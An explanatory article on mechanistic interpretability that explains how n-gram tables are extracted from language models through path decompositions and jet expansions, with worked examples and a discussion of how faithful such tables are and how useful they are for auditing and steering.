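# Extracting n-gram paths and other readable structures from large language models, and their use for auditing and steering

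## What n-grams, paths and extracted structures are

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, based on the text so far. A token is a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Large language models do this with a neural network whose weights, often billions of numbers, are learned from large amounts of text. Reading these numbers gives a person almost no idea why the model prefers one continuation to another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from the weights what the model computes. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

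An *n-gram* is a sequence of n tokens, so "at least" is a bigram and "as well as" a trigram. Some researchers look for parts of a network simple enough to print as a table. Certain paths through a network depend on so few tokens that a computer can list every input they could receive and every score they give. In *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) extracted such tables from several open models by *jet expansion*, which rewrites a network as a sum of simpler functions plus a remainder. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, the first version of the paper, published in October 2024, already aimed at a method that works without data, training or sampling from the model.

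### Predicting the next token

The n-gram chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), opens with an unfinished sentence: "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully ...". Most readers would expect *blue*, *green* or *clear*, and hardly anyone would expect *refrigerator*. A language model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a passage, it picks a token, appends it to the text and predicts again.

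Chen and colleagues ran the phrase "new simple neural architecture, the Transformer" through several models. The models receive it as eight tokens, because the last word splits into *Trans* and *former*. At each position, the model predicts the next token from the tokens so far. GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model with 2.7 billion weights, ranks *network* first after *neural*, *which* after the comma, *neural* after *the*, and *former* after *Trans*.

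### Inside a transformer

GPT-Neo is a *transformer*, the design behind most large language models. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer as a series of additions to one running vector (a list of numbers) at each token's position. The steps are easiest to follow at a single position, such as that of *the* in the example phrase.

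The model first looks up the vector for *the* in the *embedding*, a table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Some models add information about the token's position, but the vector is otherwise the same in every sentence, whatever words come before *the*.

The vector then goes through a stack of blocks that alternate between two kinds. An *attention* block brings in information from other positions through several *attention heads* that work in parallel. Each head computes a weight for the current token and every earlier one, uses those weights to average their vectors, multiplies the average by learned matrices and adds the result to the vector at the current position. This is how information about *neural* and *architecture* can reach the position of *the*. An *MLP* block (multilayer perceptron, also called a "feed-forward network") works on each position separately. It multiplies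 the vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the vector. GPT-Neo-2.7B has 32 blocks of each kind. Modern transformers also rescale the vector before each block, which is called layer normalisation.

Neither kind of block overwrites what was there before. The running sum is the *residual stream*, and after the last block its state at position $i$ is

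$$x_i = e_i + \sum_{\ell} a_{\ell,i} + \sum_{\ell} m_{\ell,i}$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of the token at that position, $a_{\ell,i}$ is what attention block $\ell$ added and $m_{\ell,i}$ is what MLP block $\ell$ added. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states the consequence as a proposition: the residual stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions.

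At the end, another learned matrix, the *unembedding*, turns the final vector into one raw score, or *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If the vocabulary held only three tokens, with logits of 3 for *former*, 2 for *port* and 0 for *late*, their probabilities would be about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. Lowering one token's logit by 1 divides its probability relative to any other token's by about 2.7, which helps in judging the size of effects that experiments report in logits.

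### A bigram table worked by hand

An n-gram model does the same job with no network at all. It predicts the next token from the previous n minus 1 tokens and ignores everything earlier. For a bigram model this means one previous token, and the simplest way to get the probabilities is to count:

$$P(\text{next} \mid \text{previous}) = \frac{\text{number of times the pair occurs}}{\text{number of times the previous word occurs}}$$

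An example corpus (a body of text) has four sentences: "Make sure you arrive at noon. Make tea at home. Make sure at least one window is shut. Stay at least an hour." The word *at* occurs four times and *make* three times, so their entries are as follows.

| Previous word | Next word | Count | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| at | least | 2 | 0.50 |
| at | noon | 1 | 0.25 |
| at | home | 1 | 0.25 |
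| make | sure | 2 | 0.67 |
| make | tea | 1 | 0.33 |

Real tables differ only in size. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto (2026) show counts from spoken queries about restaurants in Berkeley, where *want* follows *I* 827 times and *eat* follows *I* 9 times.

Anyone can look up how likely this model is to write *least* after *at*. An editor can stop it from ever doing so by deleting that row and dividing its probability between *noon* and *home*, so that each has 0.5. To make *tea* more likely after *make*, the editor can raise "make tea" to 0.5 and lower "make sure" by the same amount. Neither edit changes the rows of the other word, and the editor can list in advance every situation in which the model will behave differently.

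However, n-gram models use very little context. In the Walden Pond sentence, a bigram model predicts the next word from *beautifully* alone. A trigram model uses one more word. Jurafsky and Martin print a sentence that a trigram model generated from Jane Austen's novels, in which neighbouring words fit together but the whole makes no sense. Longer n-grams capture more context, but the tables grow very quickly. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion bigrams and 125 trillion trigrams.

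### Where the same association lies in a language model

OLMo-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, has also learned that *least* often follows *at*, but no single weight stores this fact. The logit for *least* depends on the embedding of *at*, what the attention and MLP blocks add to the residual stream, and the unembedding column for *least*. All of these also affect other predictions. Shrinking the column for *least* makes "at least" rarer, but also "last but not least". Changing the embedding of *at* affects how the model treats every phrase containing that word, and the MLP matrices act on every token at every position.

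Chen and colleagues start from the observation that knowledge and computation have the same layout in an n-gram table, because each sequence has its own entry and the model predicts by reading that entry. In a large language model the two layouts differ, and they blame this mismatch for the difficulty of removing toxic knowledge, deleting private information or adding a new policy after training. Their conference slides, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Jet Expansions*, compare language models with symbolic systems, which are programs built from explicit rules and facts. An engineer can remove a behaviour from a symbolic system by deleting the rule responsible for it. To do so in a language model, the engineer has to fine-tune it, or train it further on chosen examples, which spreads changes diffusely over the weights. The slides describe the "control handle" as explicit and local in the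 symbolic system and as implicit and distributed in the language model. A *handle* here is an identified internal structure that someone can inspect or change to check or alter behaviour.

The contrast makes symbolic systems look slightly better than they are. Deleting "at least" from a bigram table removes the phrase but not the idea, because a model with enough other entries can still write "no fewer than". Explicit units make an edit easy to carry out and verify, but they may not match what the editor cares about.

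### N-grams counted in text and n-grams computed from weights

One place to look for explicit units is in the paths through the architecture. A *path* is one route from the input tokens to the logits that passes through chosen blocks and skips the others. MLP blocks take no input from other positions, so a path that skips every attention block depends only on the current token. A researcher can build a complete bigram table by feeding this path each token in the vocabulary and recording the scores. A path through one attention block can also carry in an earlier token, which gives a trigram table, or a table of *skip-trigrams* if other tokens can come between them. These routes are called *n-gram paths*. The shortest runs directly from embedding to unembedding, and Elhage and colleagues give *Barack* followed by *Obama* as a typical bigram it stores.

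In the example phrase, a bigram path cannot explain why GPT-Neo favours *neural* after *the*, because it gives the same scores after *the* in every sentence. Attention must have brought in the earlier words. A bigram path might produce the step from *Trans* to *former*, but a preceding mention of neural architecture also makes "Transformer" more likely. On the same phrase, GPT-2, an older model, ranks *ient* first, as in "transient". A model's top prediction is not enough to identify the path that produced it; that requires a way to break the computation into parts.

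An n-gram table can list *corpus n-grams*, which are counted from a text and describe that text, or *in-model n-grams*, which are computed by running tokens through a path in a model and describe its weights. Chen and colleagues see two advantages in in-model n-grams: they don't require preparing a dataset and running the model over it, and they involve no fitting procedure that could introduce artefacts. But different paths through one model give different tables, so someone has to choose which to print.

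We also shouldn't expect the two kinds of table to agree in general. Elhage and colleagues note that in a model with no attention or MLP blocks, the direct path is the whole model and would ideally reproduce the bigram statistics of the training text. In a larger model, other components predict many of the same pairs, and the direct path tends to supply what they leave out. A low in-model score for a common phrase may therefore mean only that other components predict it.

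### Readable, faithful, useful for control

There are three separate questions about an extracted table: can people read it, does it describe what the model actually does, and can anyone use it to change the model's behaviour? Being readable does not settle the other two. For example, the ten highest-ranked bigrams that Chen and colleagues extracted from the fully trained OLMo-7B include "make sure", "at least" and "more than". These are readable, but they are also ordinary English, and a list of common phrases compiled without any model would look much the same.

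Jacovi and Goldberg named this gap in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and it can be either one without the other. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

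Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly and compare an explanation with it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers instead use proxies, which rest on different assumptions and whose verdicts can vary with the task and the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that a check must at minimum be able to refute the explanation. A method that gives the same output for random weights as for the model's own explains nothing about the model. In-model bigrams appear to meet this minimum. Before training, when OLMo's weights were still random, the top entries were nonsense such as "ICUirling". This shows that the bigram tables depend on the weights, but not that the model relies on the tables when it predicts.

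*Ablation* gets closer to that by removing or overwriting a component and measuring how the output changes. Chen and colleagues found an attention head in OLMo-7B whose trigram table suggested a role in mathematical writing, with "Lemma let s" as an example. To test this, they computed the logit of *s* after "Lemma let" with and without the head. If the logit falls when the head is removed, the head was contributing to that prediction. A small fall is harder to interpret, because other components may do the same job and compensate for the missing one. Researchers can also use ablation to test a *circuit*, a subset of components and connections that they claim carries out a particular behaviour. Ablating the circuit should damage the behaviour, and ablating everything else should preserve it. These tests measure the circuit's faithfulness, which is a matter of degree.

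A structure may describe a model faithfully and still be of little use for controlling it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, warns that an analysis may find one real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour, and that a causally validated mechanism does not automatically bring reliable control. A more basic obstacle is that an extracted table is only a copy, so deleting "at least" from it changes nothing in OLMo. Somebody still has to find a change to the weights or to the running computation that has the intended effect and few others. Inspection does not require such a change. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats auditing and control as separate applications, and an auditor might still use a table that nobody can edit to notice something that ordinary tests had missed.

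### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Researchers can show algebraically that a transformer equals a sum of paths plus a remainder. This is true by construction, so it doesn't show how much any given path matters. Researchers inspect the tables and single neurons to see whether people can recognise a pattern in them. They also compare an extracted structure's predictions with the full model's to measure how much of the output it accounts for, though two systems can agree for different reasons. Removal experiments are the usual way to test whether the model depends on the structure. Some researchers build or train models whose structure they know beforehand, which lets them check whether an extraction method gives the right answer, but these models are small or unusual.

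For auditing, the most informative comparison is often between two versions of one model, such as a base model and its chat version. Chen and colleagues report that toxic associations persist between those two versions, although one standard toxicity score falls to zero. Evidence about control has to come from editing or *steering*, which means changing a model's outputs by intervening on its internal computation or on how it selects tokens, without ordinary retraining. Such experiments have to measure whether the intended behaviour changed and what else changed.

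## Mathematical evidence: writing a transformer as a sum of paths

A network can be written exactly as a sum of paths when all its blocks are *linear*, meaning that each block only multiplies its input by a fixed matrix. Useful language models aren't linear, but attempts to decompose them start from this case.

Take a residual network with two linear blocks, whose matrices are $A_1$ and $A_2$, an embedding matrix $E$ and an unembedding matrix $U$. Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so it turns $x$ into $x + Ax$. This is the same as $(I + A)x$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The whole network is a product of brackets, and multiplying them out gives a sum:

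$$f = U(I + A_2)(I + A_1)E = UE + UA_1E + UA_2E + UA_2A_1E$$

The term $UE$ skips both blocks, $UA_1E$ passes through only block 1, $UA_2E$ through only block 2, and $UA_2A_1E$ through both. If every matrix is a single number, with $U = E = 1$, $A_1 = 2$ and $A_2 = 3$, the network multiplies its input by $4 \times 3 = 12$, and the four paths contribute 1, 2, 3 and 6.

Each further block doubles the number of paths, because every existing path can either enter the new block or skip it. For $L$ blocks, Chen and colleagues write the network as a sum over all subsets $S$ of the blocks:

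$$f = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,L\}} U\,W_S\,E$$

Here $W_S$ is the product of the matrices in $S$, or the identity if $S$ is empty. The sum has $2^L$ terms and leaves no remainder. A researcher could study each term separately. For example, Chen and colleagues suggest in the first version of their paper that the size of $W_S$ could measure the path's importance. GPT-Neo-2.7B has 64 blocks, and a linear network of that depth would have about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ paths.

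Real blocks apply a non-linear function $\gamma$, so the brackets no longer multiply out. Block 2 receives $x + \gamma_1(x)$ and returns $\gamma_2(x + \gamma_1(x))$, which in general differs from $\gamma_2(x) + \gamma_2(\gamma_1(x))$. The final residual stream of a two-block network is therefore a sum of three terms, rather than the four a linear network would give, and a network with $L$ blocks has $L + 1$ terms.

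### Residual networks as ensembles

In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) applied the path view to image classifiers that add each block's output to a running sum, much as transformers do. They drew a three-block network as a branching tree and counted $2^n$ paths for $n$ blocks. They argued that such a network behaves like an *ensemble*, a group of models whose predictions are combined by voting or averaging.

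Veit and colleagues got their evidence by deleting and reordering parts of trained networks. They trained a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, along with a 15-layer VGG network, which has no skip connections. Deleting any one layer of the VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting a block from the residual network usually made no noticeable difference, though deleting one that shrinks the image had a modest effect. They explain this by counting paths. The VGG network has a single path, which any deletion breaks, while deleting a residual block leaves half the paths intact. Deleting 10 blocks leaves $2^{44}$ of the original $2^{54}$ paths, or about one in a thousand, yet the error rate was only around 0.2. The error also rose smoothly when they shuffled the blocks.

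They then measured how much each path contributes to the *gradient*, the set of derivatives that training uses to adjust the weights. More than 95% of the paths pass through 19 to 35 blocks, but the gradient along a path shrinks roughly exponentially with its length, and paths longer than about 20 blocks contributed almost nothing.

NIPS accepted the paper and published its reviews, in which two reviewers objected to the path count (NIPS, 2016). One wrote that the tree is mathematically accurate only if the blocks are linear, and that otherwise each block adds only one path. Another could find at most four models in the three-block formula, but noted that the gradient is a sum over exponentially many paths. A third reviewer had a simpler explanation for the deletion results: each block's output is small compared with the sum of all the blocks' outputs, so removing one changes little. This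 reviewer's experiments confirmed the size difference.

The remark about gradients turns out to be right, and Chen and colleagues show why. By the chain rule, the derivative of the stack of blocks is

$$Df(x_0) = (I + D\gamma_L)\cdots(I + D\gamma_2)(I + D\gamma_1)$$

where $D\gamma_\ell$ is the matrix of derivatives of block $\ell$ at the input it actually receives. Once someone chooses an input, all of these are fixed matrices, and the product expands into $2^L$ terms exactly as in the linear network. The exponential count therefore holds for the derivative at one input. It does not give $2^L$ independent functions from inputs to outputs, and an n-gram table needs such a function. The deletion experiments are good evidence that trained residual networks tolerate damage, but they don't repair the algebra.

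### Bigrams and skip-trigrams

Elhage and colleagues instead simplified the algebra by training small transformers with attention blocks but no MLP blocks, and by leaving layer normalisation out of the main derivation.

With no attention blocks either, only the direct path is left, and the model is $W_U W_E$, the unembedding times the embedding. This product is a bigram table in compressed form. With a residual stream of 768 dimensions, as in most of the paper's models, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the model stores the whole table in two matrices of about 38 million numbers each.

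Adding one attention block gives a second kind of path. If $t_j$ stands for the token at position $j$, the logits at position $i$ are

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\,t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\,t_j$$

The left-hand term is the bigram table again. In the double sum, $A^h_{ij}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to position $j$, and $W^h_{OV}$ combines the two matrices that the head applies to the information it moves. Elhage and colleagues call $W_U W^h_{OV} W_E$ the *OV circuit* (output-value). It gives the effect of an attended token on the logit of each possible next token. The attention weights come from the *QK circuit* (query-key), $W_E^\top W^h_{QK} W_E$, which scores how strongly each token attends to each other token. Together, the two circuits score skip-trigrams such as *keep ... in mind*, where *keep* is the source token and *in* is the current one. The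 model is therefore a bigram table plus one set of skip-trigrams for each head.

However, a head can't store each skip-trigram separately, because a skip-trigram's score is the product of two factors, one that depends on the source and current tokens and one that depends on the source and next tokens. Suppose a head gives *keep* an attention weight of 0.5 from both *in* and *at*, and its OV circuit raises both *mind* and *bay* by 2 logits after *keep*. The head then adds 1 logit to the correct phrases "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay", but also to the incorrect phrases "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights of their models. The errors are hard to explain from a model's outputs alone because they result from how the head stores information.

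The decomposition is exact only if the attention weights are recorded from one run of the model and held constant. The logits are then a linear function of the tokens, and the sum above is complete. But the weights come from a softmax over all earlier positions, so they add up to 1, and more attention to one token leaves less for the others. If another word in the sentence gets most of the attention, the contribution from *keep* shrinks. A head could even attend strongly to a token that has no effect of its own, which would switch off the head's other skip-trigrams whenever that token is present. No sum of independent skip-trigram scores can reproduce this. The table lists what each source token contributes per unit of attention, but the amount of attention it gets depends on the rest of the context.

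### How two layers make an induction head

Most heads in the one-layer models copy, meaning they raise the logit of a token that has already appeared. By one measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model did this to a significant degree. With only one layer, a head can copy a token to places where it is plausible in general, but it can't check what followed the current token earlier in the same text. A two-layer model can do this using what Elhage and colleagues call an *induction head*.

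Suppose *Trans* and *former* appear next to each other early in a text, and *Trans* appears again later. The mechanism has four steps:

1. At the position of the early *former*, a head in layer 1 attends to the previous token and writes into the residual stream that this token was *Trans*.
2. In layer 2, the induction head computes a *key* for every position, a vector that determines which positions will attend to it. The key at *former* now carries information about *Trans*.
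3. At the later *Trans*, the induction head computes a *query*, which it compares with all the keys. The query for *Trans* matches the key at *former*, so the head attends there.
4. The OV circuit copies the attended token, which raises the logit of *former*.

Elhage and colleagues tested this account by giving the model sequences of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right positions, even though learned statistics about which words follow each other are useless for such sequences. The heads have learned a rule that applies to any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. A bigram table could reproduce this rule only if its entries changed with every new text.

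The expansion has more terms with two attention layers. It contains the direct path, the individual heads of both layers, and pairs in which a layer-2 head moves what a layer-1 head has already moved. Elhage and colleagues measured how much these pairs affect the model's error by running it repeatedly with recorded attention weights and blocking the longer paths. The pairs had little effect, but the test held the attention weights fixed, so it missed another way the layers interact. In an induction head, layer 1 changes where layer 2 attends. This happens inside the softmax, so the attention scores need a separate expansion.

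A software bug affected the published diagram of which heads in this model feed into which. The corrected diagram showed more interaction between heads. The previous-token head kept its role, but two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### Where the exact split stops

MLP blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and their activation function prevents multiplying out the brackets. ReLU, the simplest such function, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If one path contributes 3 to a neuron's input and another contributes −1, the neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(3 - 1) = 2$. Treating the paths separately gives $\text{ReLU}(3) + \text{ReLU}(-1) = 3$. The difference of 1 comes from the interaction between the paths and can't be assigned to either one. Many attention heads also exchange information with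 MLP blocks, so Elhage and colleagues expect their method to cover less than the remaining third of the parameters.

Layer normalisation causes a milder problem. Most of it is linear and can be merged into neighbouring matrices, but it also divides the vector by its standard deviation, which depends on all the paths together. If one path's contribution grows, the divisor usually grows too, and every other path then has less effect on the logits. Elhage and colleagues treat this as a variable reweighting. Each normalisation step scales all the paths through it by the same factor, which preserves their relative sizes, but comparing paths that go through different layers is harder.

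### Jets

Chen and colleagues keep the non-linear blocks and replace each one by polynomials. They start from Taylor's theorem, which describes a smooth function $f$ at a point $y$ by using its derivatives at another point $x$:

$$f(y) = f(x) + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{j!}\,D^j f(x)\,(y - x)^{\otimes j} + O(\|y - x\|^{k+1})$$

For a function of one variable, each term in the sum is the $j$-th derivative times $(y - x)^j / j!$. The *$k$-jet* of $f$ at $x$, written $J^k f(x)$, is the polynomial on the right without the error term. The point $x$ is called the *centre* and $y$ is called the *variate*. For $f(x) = x^2$ with centre 3, the 0-jet is the constant 9, the 1-jet is the tangent line $9 + 6(y - 3)$, and the 2-jet is the function itself. At $y = 4$, the three jets equal 9, 15 and 16.

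The centre and the variate can both be functions of the input tokens, so Chen and colleagues can manipulate whole computations instead of the vectors that one sentence produces.

The central result is a lemma about sums. Suppose a block receives $\bar{x} = x_1 + \dots + x_N$, where each $x_i$ comes from a different path. Choose *jet weights* $w_i$ that are not negative and add up to 1. Then

$$J^k f(\bar{x}) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,J^k f(x_i) + O(r^{k+1}), \qquad r = \max_i\, w_i \|x_i - \bar{x}\|$$

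The proof first writes $f(y)$ as $\sum_i w_i f(y)$, a weighted sum of $N$ copies of itself, which is valid because the weights add up to 1. It then expands each copy around a different centre $x_i$ and sets $y = \bar{x}$. The left side is $f(\bar{x})$, because a jet evaluated at its own centre is exact. The right side is the weighted sum of the $N$ jets plus their $N$ Taylor errors, which depend on how far each part lies from the whole sum.

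### ReLU with inputs 3 and −1

The choice of weights affects the estimated output of the neuron that receives 3 and −1. The variate is the sum, 2, and the correct output is also 2. The first-order jet centred on 3 has value 3 and slope 1 there, so it gives $3 + 1 \times (2 - 3) = 2$. The jet centred on −1 has value 0 and slope 0, so it gives 0. Equal weights produce $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0 = 1$, half the true output, and the estimate is exact only when all the weight is on 3.

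This choice fails for other inputs. With 1 and −3, the correct output is 0, but the jet centred on 1 gives −2. The jet centred on −3 gives 0, so all the weight has to go to the negative input. Chen and colleagues show that when the inputs have opposite signs, the weight goes to the one whose sign matches the sum. When they have the same sign, any weights work. ReLU therefore has an exact first-order expansion for almost every input, provided that the weights depend on the input.

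They extend this in a second lemma, which states that residual networks whose only non-linearities are ReLUs have exact first-order expansions. With several neurons, the weights must also be able to differ between them. If one path delivers 3 and 1 to two neurons and another delivers −1 and −3, the neurons need opposite weights. The second lemma does not cover softmax attention or normalisation, which transformers also contain.

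An exact result here requires choosing the right weight from the sign of the sum, which depends on both paths. The jet centred on 3 also uses the −1 from the other path, because its variate is the full sum. The paths are even less separate in a linear block, where the first-order jet gives the complete output whatever its centre, and the individual paths appear only after someone regroups the terms.

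Zeroth-order jets with fixed weights keep the paths separate, since each path depends only on its own centre, but they lose accuracy. For inputs 3 and 1, they return a value from 1 to 3, depending on the weights, while ReLU applied to the sum returns 4. They can't reproduce even a plain sum, because they replace it with an average. Chen and colleagues use zeroth-order jets with equal weights for their n-gram tables, where each path must depend only on its own few tokens.

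### Two blocks, then any number

Applied twice, the lemma recovers the four paths of the linear network. Let $x_0$ be the embedding, $x_1 = \gamma_1(x_0)$ the output of block 1, and Dec the decoder, which consists of the final normalisation and the unembedding. The full network is

$$f = \text{Dec}\big(x_0 + x_1 + \gamma_2(x_0 + x_1)\big)$$

The obstacle is $\gamma_2(x_0 + x_1)$, which mixes the embedding with the output of block 1. Expanding it around the centres $x_0$ and $x_1$ gives one part for each, with weights $w_0$ and $w_1$. The decoder then receives four parts instead of three, and a second expansion, with weights $\bar{w}_0$ to $\bar{w}_3$, separates them. At order 0 the resulting paths are:

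| Blocks on the path | Contribution to the logits |
|---|---|
| none | $\bar{w}_0\,\text{Dec}(x_0)$ |
| 1 | $\bar{w}_1\,\text{Dec}(\gamma_1(x_0))$ |
| 2 | $\bar{w}_2\,\text{Dec}(w_0\,\gamma_2(x_0))$ |
| 1 and 2 | $\bar{w}_3\,\text{Dec}(w_1\,\gamma_2(\gamma_1(x_0)))$ |

If block 1 is an attention block and block 2 is an MLP block, the path that skips both blocks and the path that goes through only block 2 are bigram paths.

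The general algorithm, `jet_expand`, does the same for one block of any residual network. The user supplies the block's number, a set of centres and an order $k$. The algorithm expands the block around every centre, does the same for the skip connection that bypasses it, and subtracts the total from the true residual stream to get the remainder $\delta$. The expanded terms can serve as centres for the next block. After the decoder, the model has the form

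$$f(x) = \sum_{e} e(x, w) + \delta(x, w)$$

where each $e$ is a path from input to logits. The user can set equal weights or search for the weights that make the remainder smallest on a given input.

Expanding every block produces $2^L$ paths, too many to evaluate in a large model, so researchers choose which to extract. Some choices reproduce older techniques. The *logit lens*, for example, applies the decoder to the residual stream after an intermediate block to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. Chen and colleagues show that this is a zeroth-order expansion of the decoder with that intermediate state as its only centre. Deleting a block, as Veit and colleagues did, is also a zeroth-order expansion, with the state before the deleted block as the centre.

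### What the lemma guarantees

The error term $O(r^{k+1})$ only describes how the error behaves as $r$ approaches zero. In a trained model with a given input, $r$ is fixed, and the lemma does not guarantee that it is small. The distance between a part $x_i$ and the whole sum is the length of the sum of everything else in the residual stream. For a path that contains only the embedding of the current token, that sum is everything the attention and MLP blocks have added.

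A small $r$ doesn't by itself show that the error is small, because the notation also hides a constant that depends on the weights. With $N$ equal weights, $r$ is the largest distance from a centre to the sum, divided by $N$. Doubling the number of centres therefore halves $r$, even if those distances and the actual error stay the same. To compensate, the constant may have to grow as fast as $N^{k+1}$, and in the full expansion $N$ doubles with every block.

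Raising the order $k$ need not help either. In the ReLU example, all derivatives beyond the first are zero, so equal weights give 1 instead of 2 at every order from 1 upwards. For some smooth functions, higher orders increase the error. For example, normalisation involves division, and at $x = 3$, where $1/x$ is one third, the jets of $1/x$ centred on 1 give 1, −1, 3 and −5 for orders 0 to 3. Chen and colleagues say that remainders generally do not vanish as $k$ increases, because the user chooses the centres.

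They also acknowledge that expansions are not unique. Different centres, weights and orders give different paths for the same model, and a small remainder isn't enough to choose between them. If a ReLU neuron receives 3 and 1, the first-order jets centred on 3 and on 1 both give 4, the correct output. The remainder is therefore zero whether all the weight is on 3, all of it is on 1, or it is split equally. In such a case, no one can use the jet weights to determine which input mattered more.

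Chen and colleagues reply that jet expansions are algebraic rewrites of a computation, meant to aid interpretation and not to provide approximation guarantees. They often measure a small remainder on individual sentences. They expect a large remainder for bigram paths, since a language model does much more than predict each token from the one before it. They compare jet expansions to a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, a few of which can be informative even if they don't reconstruct the whole signal.

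This defence of extracting a partial structure is reasonable but limited. Any function $g$ satisfies $f = g + (f - g)$, so writing a model as some paths plus a remainder is no evidence that those paths matter. The Fourier comparison is also somewhat generous, because a signal has only one set of Fourier coefficients, whereas the jet paths change with the user's choices. Unlike an arbitrary $g$, however, a jet path consists of the model's own embedding, blocks and unembedding, which makes it a sensible candidate for something the model computes.

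## Evidence from inspection: tables, neurons and rules read out of trained models

Chen and colleagues extracted n-gram tables from OLMo-7B, Llama-2-7B and some fine-tuned versions of Llama-2, and read them to work out what individual parts of the models do. Other researchers have looked for similar patterns in single neurons and in the outputs of attention heads.

### Computing a bigram table

Chen and colleagues extract bigrams from the direct path and from the paths that pass through exactly one MLP block. The procedure for one table is short:

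1. Stack the embedding vectors of all tokens in the vocabulary into a matrix, with one row per token.
2. For the direct path, leave the rows as they are. For an MLP path, run every row through that MLP and keep only what the MLP returns, without the embedding that the skip connection would carry along.
3. Apply the model's final normalisation to each row.
4. Multiply by the unembedding matrix. The number in row $x$ and column $i$ is the score for token $i$ after token $x$.
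5. Apply softmax to each row.

A model with two-dimensional vectors is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the embedding of *at* is (7, 1). Llama-2's version of normalisation divides a vector by its root mean square, which is 5 here, so the normalised vector is (1.4, 0.2). Suppose also that one MLP turns the embedding of *at* into (1, 7), which normalises to (0.2, 1.4). With the unembedding vectors below, the two paths give these scores, with probabilities in brackets:

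| Next token | Unembedding vector | Direct path | MLP path |
|---|---|---|---|
| least | (2, 0) | 2.8 (0.71) | 0.4 (0.02) |
| noon | (1, 1) | 1.6 (0.21) | 1.6 (0.07) |
| home | (0, 3) | 0.6 (0.08) | 4.2 (0.91) |

The two tables disagree about *at*, but neither is wrong, because they describe different parts of the model.

Normalisation also discards the size of the MLP's output. If the MLP returned (0.01, 0.07) instead of (1, 7), its row in the table would be the same, since both vectors normalise to (0.2, 1.4). In the running model, a vector that small would barely change the residual stream. An MLP table therefore gives the direction of the MLP's effect on the prediction, but not how large the effect is.

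The table is also computed from an input that MLP 19 never receives in normal use, the embedding alone. When OLMo-7B processes text, MLP 19 receives the embedding plus everything that earlier blocks have added. This difference matters most for late blocks. The procedure gives a bigram table for MLP 19 even if it responds mainly to context when the model reads real sentences.

### Trigrams and the cost of longer tables

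For trigrams, the algorithm gives one attention head the embeddings of two tokens and isolates the contribution of the earlier one. It drops the skip connection, then applies the final normalisation and the unembedding as before. In the first version of their paper, Chen and colleagues leave out positional embeddings for simplicity. The model's position encoding determines whether the entries are ordinary trigrams or skip-trigrams.

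Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a bigram table for a single head has $32{,}000^2$ scores, or about 1.02 billion, which take up about 2 gigabytes at two bytes each. A trigram table has $32{,}000^3$ scores, or about 33 trillion, and would fill about 66 terabytes. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads. Chen and colleagues ran these experiments on servers with 128 CPUs and one terabyte of memory. A program can compute trigram scores in batches and keep only the highest, but it must still compute every score to be sure of finding them. A table of four-token sequences would have about $10^{18}$ entries. The published tables stop at n = 3, and Chen and colleagues leave longer contexts to future work. They suggest that larger input spaces may require sampling or search heuristics, which would not guarantee a complete table.

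Even a billion scores are too many to read. Chen and colleagues compare models using the top 1,000 bigrams from each, about one entry in a million, so the choice of ranking strongly affects what people see. The scores they plot for OLMo lie between 0 and 1, which suggests that they rank pairs by the probability of the second token given the first. Such a ranking favours pairs whose first token almost determines the second, however rare the first token is. That would explain why "of the" isn't in OLMo's top ten even though it is one of the most common pairs in English, since many other words can follow *of*.

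### Suffixes and phrase templates

Chen and colleagues read the tables for single MLPs and found several that favour particular word endings or function words:

| Model | MLP | Favoured next tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 1 | -ly, else |
| OLMo-7B | 3 | -ing |
| OLMo-7B | 9 | -'t |
| OLMo-7B | 17 | than |
| OLMo-7B | 19 | -s |
| Llama-2-7B | 6 | -ing |
| Llama-2-7B | 7 | -es |
| Llama-2-7B | 18 | -ing, -ity |
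| Llama-2-7B | 19 | -ly |

Roles and components don't match one to one. Two MLPs in Llama-2-7B favour "-ing", and one of them also favours "-ity". An auditor who found only one of the two, MLP 6, would miss part of what the model does with "-ing".

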